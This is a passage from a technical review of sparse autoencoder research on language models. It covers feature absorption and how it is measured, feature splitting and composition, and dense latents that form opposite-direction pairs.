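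Competition explains only part of these misses. When k was 80 or more, the general latent's median rank on such tokens was between 500 and 2,900. Its value was still among the top few percent of all latents, but far too low for a slightly larger k to activate it.

### The proof and its assumptions

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the L1 loss by following a continuous path from the correct pair to the absorbed one. The number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and the encoder directions e and decoder directions d are

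e₁ = f₁ − δf₂, d₁ = f₁

e₂ = f₂, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

When the parent occurs alone, the latents output 1 and 0, which reconstructs f₁. When both features occur, they output 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂. The error is therefore zero for every δ. If the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and both occur with probability p₁₁, the expected L1 norm is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

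This falls steadily as δ rises, so gradient descent along this path leads to full absorption.

With the probabilities used above, the formula gives a fall from 0.30 to 0.25, not to 0.271. The difference arises because d₂ grows from length 1 to length 1.41, which exploits the same loophole as rescaling a latent to shrink its penalty. If every decoder direction has length 1, the specific latent has to output √(1 + δ²), and the norm becomes

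p₁₀ + p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

This also falls for every δ between 0 and 1, so the conclusion survives, but the total gain is about 40 percent smaller.

The proof also assumes perpendicular features of constant strength, a child that never occurs without its parent, and an autoencoder without biases. It compares only the dictionaries along this one path. The comparison shows that the correct pair is not optimal, but it doesn't show that full absorption is the best of all dictionaries.

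A penalty on the number of active latents (L0) changes in a single step along the path. For any δ below 1, the general latent still fires on f₁ + f₂, only more weakly, so L0 stays at 0.30. It drops to 0.25 when δ reaches 1. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the drop comes earlier, when 1 − δ falls below the latent's threshold.

### Absorption in toy autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. One feature fired on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When all four fired independently, the autoencoder learned each one perfectly.

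They then made one change, so that one of the rare features fired only together with the common one, still on 5 percent of inputs. The common feature's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present. The rare feature's latent had a decoder direction that mixed the two features. The other two latents stayed correct. Superposition and a shortage of latents cannot explain the result, because the features' directions did not overlap and each feature could have had its own latent.

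Full absorption depends on the parent always having the same strength, because the specific latent adds a fixed proportion of the parent's direction. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, they found partial absorption:

| Parent strength | Child strength | General latent's output | Specific latent's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
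| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These outputs fit the formula in the proof with δ at about 0.78. The specific latent outputs √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27 and supplies 0.78 of the parent, and the general latent adds whatever is missing. When the parent's strength is below 0.78, nothing is missing, so the general latent turns off. A threshold set for normal outputs near 1 would also miss the cases where the general latent outputs only 0.22 or 0.12, so a researcher who counts only complete failures to fire would overlook them.

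Absorption also appeared in another run without a strict hierarchy, where the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time. When both occurred, the general latent output 0.67 instead of 1, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.33. This causes an error of about 0.1 whenever the child occurs alone, because its latent then adds part of the absent parent.

It is less clear that this weaker absorption is an optimum. Chanin and colleagues give a penalty coefficient of 0.00003 for their main toy experiment, and a rough calculation with that value puts the best δ very close to zero. The coefficient would have to be more than a thousand times larger for 0.33 to be the best value. Either this run used a stronger penalty or training stopped before it reached the best solution.

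The BatchTopK experiment used 12 perpendicular features and an L0 of 2. Ten features each fired independently on 15 percent of inputs. The parent fired on 40 percent of inputs, and the child fired on 60 percent of those. The trained autoencoder again showed clear absorption. The true L0 of this data is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14, slightly above the budget, so a correct dictionary has to leave out some active features. An absorbed dictionary can reconstruct everything with an L0 of only 1.90. The experiment therefore confirms that a tight budget causes absorption, but it does not test a budget at or above the true L0.

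The absorbed pair is also the proven optimum for two nested features. Plascencia compared L1 autoencoders with this optimum and found that none reached it. Plascencia lists the conflict between this result and the absorption literature as an open question.

### Splitting and composition

In feature splitting, narrower latents completely replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Together they cover the concept "starts with L". A probe that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than a probe that used one, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting harmless because a researcher can easily find both latents and may prefer the finer distinction.

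Dorrell describes absorption as feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The mathematics is the same, but in practice a latent for "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words" looks like a latent for "starts with S", so nobody knows to search for the latents that cover the exceptions. There may be many of these, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted about 79 absorbing latents for a typical letter in one wide TopK autoencoder.

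Splitting can also do harm. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No single latent then represents the general category, which is a problem if the language model's behaviour depends on that category.

Feature composition merges independent concepts into one latent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, and all six features are perpendicular and have strength 1. A correct dictionary has six latents, two of which fire on each input, for an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations reconstructs the input just as well, but only one latent fires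 on each input, so the L1 norm is 1.41.

Composition needs more latents, nine instead of six here and 100 instead of 20 with ten colours and ten shapes, whereas absorption only replaces the correct pair of latents with another pair. Composition also saves little when the features are rare. Two independent features that each occur on 5 percent of inputs occur together on only 0.25 percent, so a combined latent would save a twentieth of what absorption saves in the "short" example. This may be why the four independent features in the toy experiment did not combine.

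The early experimental evidence for composition is weaker than the argument for it. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 forum post, trained autoencoders on two-dimensional data built from sets of features that occur together. In the comments, a reader showed that the true features of the first data set were not the ones the experimenters had intended. One experimenter agreed that the autoencoder had not really learned composed features there.

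Composition can also leave gaps that resemble absorption. If a dictionary has latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", sparsity favours turning off both the "red" and "triangle" latents on red triangles, although neither concept includes the other. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a similar gap in one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, where the latent for the letter S missed 682 test tokens that start with S. A single other latent fired instead on 306 of them. That latent fires on tokens with "st" anywhere in them, including "RestController", and only 56 percent of the tokens it fires on start with S.

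Across 31 autoencoders, about half of the tokens on which an absorbing latent fired did not start with the letter in question. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption involves two overlapping concepts rather than a child concept contained within its parent. Part of their evidence follows from absorption itself, because a latent that fires in place of the general latent will tend to fire where the general latent does not. But the share of tokens that start with other letters does not depend on when the general latent fires. The proof for strict hierarchies therefore covers only some of the absorption in language models.

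### Absorption as a bad stopping point

In December 2025 Tang and colleagues proposed a different explanation. In their example, a "dog" latent should respond to border collies, golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. After absorption, one latent responds only to border collies and a second responds to the other three.

They start from an encoder in which every parent concept has a latent that responds to all of its sub-concepts. They prove that, for each parent, another encoder can move at least one sub-concept to a separate latent. If some latent still responds to several features, their theorem on bad stopping points applies to the new pattern, so training might get stuck there.

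Absorption of this kind would occur because training failed to find the optimum. In the "short" example, absorption minimizes the training loss even though it isn't the solution we want, so better training makes it more complete.

The theorem is the weaker explanation of what happens in practice. Its simplified loss has no sparsity term, so it leaves out the advantage of firing one latent instead of two. The pattern without absorption, in which the "dog" latent responds to all four breeds, meets the same conditions, so the theorem doesn't explain why training would end in one pattern rather than the other. The theorem also requires each feature to activate exactly one latent. This excludes the dictionary that Chanin and colleagues regard as correct, in which a border collie activates both a "dog" latent and a "border collie" latent.

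### HiPACE and a second meaning of absorption

The HiPACE paper by Zhang and colleagues, from September 2026, derives a formula for when absorption should occur. In its model, a family of concepts such as fruits has a parent direction v, and each child has the vector uᵢ = v + αrᵢ. The directions rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other, and α sets how much the children differ. An input with k active children has the activation kv + αΣrᵢ. The objective adds a cost of λ for every latent that fires, and the theory compares two dictionaries:

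- With one latent for each child vector uᵢ, the error is zero and k latents fire, so the total cost is λk.
- With a single latent for the parent direction v, the error is α²k and one latent fires, so the total cost is α²k + λ.

The single parent latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three active children and α² = 0.25, the boundary is λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.25 with the parent latent and 1.5 with the child latents.

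Zhang and colleagues call the outcome above this boundary absorption, but the word originally meant nearly the reverse. In HiPACE a general latent replaces the specific ones, whereas in *A is for Absorption* specific latents take over cases from a general one. Each child vector uᵢ in HiPACE already contains the parent direction, as the decoder direction of the absorbing "short" latent does. By the original definition, the children have therefore taken over the parent entirely in the dictionary that HiPACE treats as free of absorption. An appendix to HiPACE acknowledges that the formula does not predict the original kind of absorption.

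The formula also does not apply to the "short" example, because a token is only one word. With one active child, k − 1 is zero, and using the parent latent alone never gives a lower sparsity penalty.

HiPACE's model does support the original argument in another way. A correct dictionary would have one latent for v and one for each rᵢ. Reconstructing an input with k active children perfectly then takes k + 1 active latents, one more than with the dictionary of child vectors. If λ is high enough that firing the rᵢ latents no longer lowers the loss, only the parent latent fires. For any given k, one of the two alternatives therefore has a loss no higher than the correct dictionary's.

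In all 30 synthetic-data settings, the formula's prediction was within 15 percent of the point at which using the parent latent gave a lower loss. This test computed the losses of the two dictionaries directly, so it mainly checks the algebra. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders, the switch came within one step of the predicted k in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences between children.

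They then tested Pythia-160m on families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they measured how much better the decoder directions matched the parent's direction than the children's. The theory predicts a smaller difference for families with a higher estimated boundary. Their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, the opposite of the prediction, which they traced to an effect of family size. A later measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on families they had not used to develop it, and random groupings of words did not reproduce these correlations. The later result is decent evidence that the dictionary's structure follows word families in this one small model, but it doesn't show how often general latents miss specific cases.

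### How absorption differs from hedging

Chanin and colleagues compare the two failures in *Feature Hedging*:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both parent and child | Only one of the two, or both if L0 is too low |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent's encoder | Gains a negative amount of the child | Gains part of the other feature, positive or negative |
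| Effect on the general latent's decoder | None | Gains the same part as the encoder |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

The row on hierarchy is a little too strict, because the toy run showed partial absorption even though the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent. The causes of the two failures also look alike under TopK, where both failures lower the reconstruction error. Removing every limit on sparsity would distinguish them. The correct pair of latents would then do as well as the absorbed pair, but a single latent that has to cover two features would still mix them.

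Hedging turns into absorption when the child feature gets its own latent, so a narrower dictionary reduces absorption only by increasing hedging. A typical language-model autoencoder probably has both problems, because it lacks latents for many features but has specific latents for many common words.

Hedging and absorption also affect different uses of a latent. Hedging makes a latent somewhat wrong both for detecting a concept and for steering the model with its decoder direction. After absorption, the general latent no longer detects its concept reliably, but its decoder direction is still correct for steering. The specific latent, such as the one for "short", still detects its own concept well, but steering with it also pushes the model towards "starts with S".

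## Measuring feature absorption in language-model autoencoders

To find absorption in a language model, researchers must know which inputs should activate a general latent. Chanin and colleagues therefore studied the first letter of a word, which a program can label without error. Every word starts with exactly one letter, so a latent for a single word such as "short" has an obvious parent, the latent for words that start with S.

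### The first-letter task

The task covers all tokens that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token goes into a prompt after a few solved examples. The prompt might begin with "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with "dog has the first letter:", and the model should answer "D". Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Gemma-2-2B does this task well for both short and long tokens.

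Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the token "dog" itself. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. The weights of the probe for D form a direction that estimates the feature "starts with D".

For each letter, they chose the autoencoder latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the letter's probe. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out. Choosing the latent by sparse probing instead gave nearly the same results. These latents did not match the probes' F1 scores in any autoencoder.

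### Why a latent for S missed "short"

In one autoencoder on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the activation does contain the first letter.

Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead. It responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", so a reader of its examples would label it as a latent for that word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so the reconstruction still gets about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally adds.

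A latent can contain a direction that the model never uses, so Chanin and colleagues also ran an ablation, which sets a latent to zero and measures how the model's answer changes. They first replaced the activation with the autoencoder's output plus its reconstruction error, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then ablated the latents one at a time and measured the effect on

m = (score of the correct letter) − (average score of the other 25 letters)

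These scores are logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Because logits are logarithmic, a drop of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical other letter. This rules out another latent, or the reconstruction error, as the source of most of what the model uses.

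Latent 1085 might instead matter because later layers use it to identify the word "short" and derive the spelling from that. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent's contribution and ablated only the remainder. The large effect disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the part of latent 1085 that points along "starts with S", as expected if the latent had absorbed that feature.

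### Turning the case into a rate

These experiments establish absorption for one word. To estimate how common it is, Chanin and colleagues automated the test:

1. Train sparse probes on one latent, then two, and so on. The first latent is a main latent for the letter, and so is each further one that raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 of these, use a random sample of 200.
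3. For each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each latent. A gradient-based approximation, integrated gradients, makes this faster.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. For example, the probe might correctly classify 1,000 tokens that start with S. If the main latents miss 150 of these, and 80 of those 150 pass the last step, the rate is 8 percent.

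A word counts as missed only if none of the main latents fires, so the first step keeps harmless feature splitting, such as the separate latents for capital and lowercase "L", out of the count.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results with an F1 gain from 0.01 to 0.05, a cosine threshold from 0 to 0.05, or a margin from 0.5 to 3.0. The cosine threshold is a weak test, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. It is meant to save compute by discarding irrelevant latents, and the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation.

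### Rates by width, L0 and design

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, L1 autoencoders that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on the Llama model. The absorption rate was higher in wider autoencoders and at lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers.

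Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured 36 autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a token as absorbed if all the main latents were inactive and another latent supplied at least 40 percent of the activation's component along the probe direction. They used this test instead of ablation. The absorption rate, averaged over the letters, was 22 to 32 percent in TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. It never exceeded 2.4 percent in TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 or more, or 7.8 percent in L1 autoencoders.

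They examined five of these autoencoders in more detail. The absorption rates below count all tokens equally, so common letters have more influence than in the averages above.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Absorbed tokens | Precision of main latent | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
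| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| L1, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

At an L0 of 40, the wider TopK autoencoder has ten times as much absorption as the narrow one, and its main latent for a letter can miss whole groups of words. In the narrow autoencoder, the letter's main latent fired on at least half of the tokens for 99 percent of two-letter beginnings such as "st". In the wide one, it did so for only 62 percent. Many latents usually absorb the missed words, and a typical one accounts for about 1 percent of a letter's misses, so finding one or two of them recovers few of the missed words.

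Raising L0 nearly eliminates absorption but makes the latents less precise. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fires on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters, so it misses few words but is useless as a detector. A low absorption rate is therefore a good sign only if precision is also acceptable.

Chanin and colleagues found the same trade-off in Gemma Scope, where latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in later layers. They caution against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differed between letters. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

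The sweeps by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested a higher value, 200 to 250, for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of the same model. In the TopK series of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, absorption is already rare at that level. The two recommendations differ partly because F1 on a spelling task and similarity between decoder directions measure different things.

Low recall can occur without absorption. In L1 autoencoders with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's tokens, but no other latent took over the tokens they missed. Across the autoencoders, the absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the share of tokens missed, compared with 0.95 for the share that were missed and taken over by another latent.

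Some misses also come from the language model. Latents for B often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", whose first letter the model represents only weakly. Both measures therefore count only tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly.

Absorption may also make it harder to edit a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and turned on the latent for another letter at its usual strength. In layers 7 to 9, the best autoencoders could often change the model's answer to the new letter, but the edit worked completely for some words and not at all for others. An absorbing latent that kept supplying the old letter would produce this pattern. They did not test that explanation, but it is consistent with their finding that editing worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

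### What the original measure leaves out

Chanin and colleagues designed their measure to count only clear cases, so it probably underestimates absorption. It excludes partial absorption because it requires that the main latents not activate at all. It also excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. For example, if the two most important latents have effects of 3.0 and 2.8, neither exceeds the other by the required margin, so the case isn't counted.

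The measure also stops working in later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has no effect on the answer, whether or not absorption has occurred. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only up to layer 17.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the ablation with a calculation from the activations. Let p be the probe direction and dᵢ the latent's decoder direction, both of length 1. The latent's contribution is

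cᵢ = zᵢ (dᵢ · p)

where zᵢ is its output. M is the total contribution of the main latents, and A is the total from other latents with positive contributions. If M is smaller than the activation's own component along p, the token's score is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The final result is the average score over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so a higher published score means less absorption.

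In the toy run with partial absorption, the general latent supplied 0.22 of the parent feature and the specific latent supplied 0.78, so the absorption score is 0.78. The original measure would have counted no absorption. The new measure also handles several absorbing latents and works at every layer. For an autoencoder with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, computing it takes about 26 minutes on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, after 33 minutes of preparation that can be reused for other autoencoders.

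But without ablation, the measure no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. It can also count interference as absorption. The method can require absorbing latents to have a minimum cosine and a minimum contribution, but the published settings exclude no latent with a positive contribution. Suppose an activation contains 1.0 of the S direction. The main latent supplies 0.9, and small overlaps from dozens of unrelated latents add 0.3 and subtract 0.2. The total is correct and no latent has absorbed the feature, but the score is 0.3 / 1.2, or 25 percent. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, where more such overlaps should occur, so interference is unlikely to be the main part of the score.

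The choice of absorption measure may affect comparisons between designs. Among autoencoders with 65,000 latents, Karvonen and colleagues found the most absorption in the L1 design. The 40-percent rule agrees at moderate L0, where the L1 autoencoder had a rate of 12 percent and the TopK one 3 percent. At an L0 of 40 or less, it gives the opposite ranking, probably because many latents in a very sparse L1 autoencoder each carry a little of the letter's direction. SAEBench adds these contributions together, while the 40-percent rule requires one latent to carry a large share.

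Absorption scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the measure. For example, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) lists separate SAEBench scores for "absorption" and "full absorption".

Both versions show absorption increasing with width. Karvonen and colleagues found that it increased between 4,000 and 65,000 latents in every autoencoder design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. It also increased in Gemma Scope autoencoders between 16,000 and a million latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, their tests based on labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different patterns. They attribute this to the small model's weaker representations of concepts such as spelling.

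### From spelling to other concepts

Researchers still rely heavily on the first-letter task. In May 2026, Cao and colleagues used it to evaluate a new design, with the same F1 threshold of 0.03 for splits. They counted a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 was above 0.4.

Absorption probably also affects features unrelated to spelling, because it arises from a hierarchy among features and the toy experiments produced it without any spelling. The measured rates are much less likely to carry over. Thousands of words start with a given letter, and a wide autoencoder has latents for many of them. Absorption has fewer opportunities to occur in a category that has few members or whose members have no latents of their own. The test also uses prompts about spelling, whereas the autoencoders learn from ordinary text, in which a word's first letter seldom matters.

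Even for spelling, the human label may not exactly match the concept the autoencoder has learned. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the words starting with that letter. The latent closely matched the label in only 5 percent of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter. More often, it fired on nearly all of the letter's words but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The researchers interpret such latents as meaning roughly "this letter is near the start".

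Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested a simpler measure. It counts a token as absorbed if none of the main latents fire but another latent does, and at least half of the tokens that activate that other latent belong to the same category. Across the TopK autoencoders, this measure had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based one. It could be used to compare autoencoders on other concepts that have labelled examples, such as animals. Its absolute rates are less reliable, since it gave 3 percent for the L1 autoencoder in the table and the probe-based measure gave 12 percent.

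In the same work, Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for hierarchies of meaning in pairs of latents where the broader one fired on at least 70 percent of the narrower one's tokens. When the broader latent fired on fewer than 1 percent of all tokens, 70 percent of the pairs were genuine categories and members, such as news media and Reuters. When it fired on more than 10 percent, only 3 percent were. Some hierarchies of meaning therefore survive in the latents, but the search can't measure how many are lost to absorption, because it includes a pair only if the broader latent still fires on most of the narrower one's tokens.

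Latents for weekdays came closer to the expected failure. In 60 percent of the cases examined, they were not nested within the latent for "time". This could be absorption, but the missing overlap does not prove that the weekday latents contain the "time" direction.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption in image models. They trained six kinds of autoencoder on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing part of Gemma-4 E2B. For most designs, they used 500,000 images to find pairs in which one latent usually fired whenever a more specific one did, and another 500,000 to test those pairs. On CLIP, 2,120 of the TopK autoencoder's latents, about a third of the total, were in such pairs. One Matryoshka autoencoder had a latent for birds, with a latent for chickens below it and latents for roosters,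 hens and eggs below that.

This selection excludes most cases of what Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption, in which the general latent turns off. They therefore tested for a soft form, in which the general latent still fires but weakens as the specific latent gets stronger. They checked whether the general latent's output was usually at least as large as the specific one's, and whether the two outputs increased together. The TopK autoencoder did poorly on both tests. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced hard absorption but still showed signs of the soft form. Results were similar for all three image models.

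The tests for soft absorption are weaker evidence than the experiments on "short", because a correct dictionary could produce the same results. In a correct dictionary, each latent's output equals the strength of its own feature. If the strengths of "bird" and "chicken" vary independently, their outputs will not increase together, and "chicken" can be the stronger of the two. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that an image of an egg can reasonably activate "egg" more strongly than "chicken". A more direct test would use a probe to find images with the same strength of "bird", then check whether the bird latent's output falls as the chicken latent's rises.

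## Judging latents that fire very often

Most autoencoders contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens and are hard to interpret from the text they fire on. Researchers disagree about whether these latents result from a fault in training.

The usual sparsity requirement does little to prevent dense latents. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so ten latents that each fire on half of the tokens add 5 to L0, the same as 500 that each fire on 1 percent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in a 2025 forum post that an L0 penalty controls the average firing frequency but not how the frequencies vary across latents. The same applies to TopK. A dense latent therefore survives training if its firings reduce the reconstruction error enough.

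In 2024, Gao and colleagues described an extreme case in which an autoencoder could learn the k directions that explain the most variance, much as principal component analysis does. This solution becomes competitive as k approaches the number of dimensions. They looked for such solutions in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 768-dimensional activations. They measured the average firing frequency of the 768 densest latents, divided by L0. Multiplying this value by 768 gives the share of all firings that come from those latents.

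Dense solutions began to appear at k = 256 and were common at k = 512, where a wider dictionary reduced the error much less than at smaller k and ablating a latent no longer had sparse effects on the model's output. The latents also seemed less interpretable, although this was an informal impression. In this case the whole dictionary has degenerated because L0 is too high, and the remedy is to lower it. A small group of dense latents in an autoencoder with a reasonable L0 is harder to judge.

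### Removing the dense directions and training again

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of the data. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. For comparison, they trained a third autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

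The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents, while the comparison autoencoder still had many. The result was the same with 32,768 latents. If the training method alone were responsible, the new autoencoder should have developed dense latents in the remaining directions. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports the same removal result and also compares training runs from different random starting points. The dense latents spanned nearly the same subspace in each run, but the individual latents differed.

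These results show that something in the activations along those directions leads to dense latents, but not that the language model has dense features there. Many sparse features might share a few directions, and one dense latent might then be an efficient way to summarize them. In that case too, removing the directions would remove the incentive to learn a dense latent.

Plascencia's diffuse autoencoders show how the test can mislead. Their dense latents probably spanned the whole activation space, so removing that subspace would have left nothing for a new autoencoder to learn. The new autoencoder would have had no dense latents, even though the data never contained a dense feature.

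The Gemma experiment is more informative than that, because removing the dense latents there leaves most of the space intact. But its comparison matches the number of latents, not the variance they explain, and a latent that fires on 30 percent of tokens probably explains far more variance than one that fires on 0.1 percent. A stricter comparison would remove other directions that explain a similar amount of variance, to the extent that such directions exist.

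### Latents in opposite pairs

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. With e for a latent's encoder direction and d for its decoder direction, the score of latent i is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If a latent's encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine of −0.95 with those of another latent, the score is about 0.90. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, because the product of two cosines close to 1 is also close to 1. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

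Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens had a score above 0.9. The trend was the same in TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers of Gemma. According to the workshop abstract, the two latents in a pair never fire together.

One would expect such a pair if the model stores a signed quantity s along a direction v, so that the activation contains s·v. Because a latent's output cannot be negative, one latent with decoder direction v outputs max(s, 0) to cover the positive values, and a second with direction −v outputs max(−s, 0) to cover the negative ones.

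A single latent could replace the pair if the constant vector contributed an offset. If s ranges from −2 to 2, the constant vector can contribute −2v, and the latent can output s + 2, which is never negative. However, this increases the L1 penalty. If s takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the single latent's average output is 2, while the pair's total output averages 1.5.

Dorrell solves the one-dimensional case for an L1 objective. When λ is small, the autoencoder reconstructs s almost exactly, and the average total output of the latents is E|s − c|, where c is the amount of v in the constant vector. The best c is the median of s. If s equals its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum has two latents, one for values above the median and one for values below it. A third latent never helps, even if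 s has a cluster of extreme values.

Each latent in such a pair fires on at most half of the inputs. Dorrell connects this to the finding that dense latents in language models fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens.

The L1 penalty can also split a single concept into two latents at its median strength. Suppose a concept is absent on 40 percent of tokens and present on 60 percent, with strengths spread evenly between 1 and 2. The median strength is about 1.17, so one latent fires when the concept is stronger than that, and the other fires when it is weaker or absent. Their total output averages about 0.68, compared with 0.90 for a single correct latent. The model has no second concept here, so a researcher who tried to name the second latent would be describing a product of the L1 penalty.

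Dorrell's proof covers only the L1 objective, but TopK and JumpReLU probably favour pairs for a similar reason. In both, leaving out a small value saves a firing. If s is usually near zero, a pair can stay off for all those inputs and add little reconstruction error, whereas a single latent that outputs s + 2 would have to fire on nearly all of them.

### Letting latents be negative

The split disappears if latents can have negative outputs. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the k values with the largest magnitude on each input, whatever their sign. In one example, using pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one latent had a positive output on "man" and a negative output on "woman". Across four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and did better on probing and steering tests.

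Dorrell credits Sun and colleagues with observing that dense opposite pairs disappear under this design. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a variant in which each latent learns separate thresholds for positive and negative values, so that the number of active latents can vary between tokens. The paper criticizes opposite pairs because they use two latents for every signed quantity and can split one coherent direction into two units.

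The waste is small because there are few dense latents. Interpretation is affected more, because a probe on one latent covers only half of the scale, and anyone who reads only the text on which that latent fires sees the same half.

Signed latents could introduce a different fault by combining unrelated features. In the smallest example of superposition, two unrelated rare features share one dimension, with one represented by positive values and the other by negative values. An ordinary autoencoder can give each feature its own latent, but a single signed latent can reconstruct both, so its two signs would have unrelated meanings. A pair of latents with opposite directions is therefore better evidence of a signed quantity when both are dense than when both are rare.

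### Six kinds of dense latent

To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the latents into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the start of the text |
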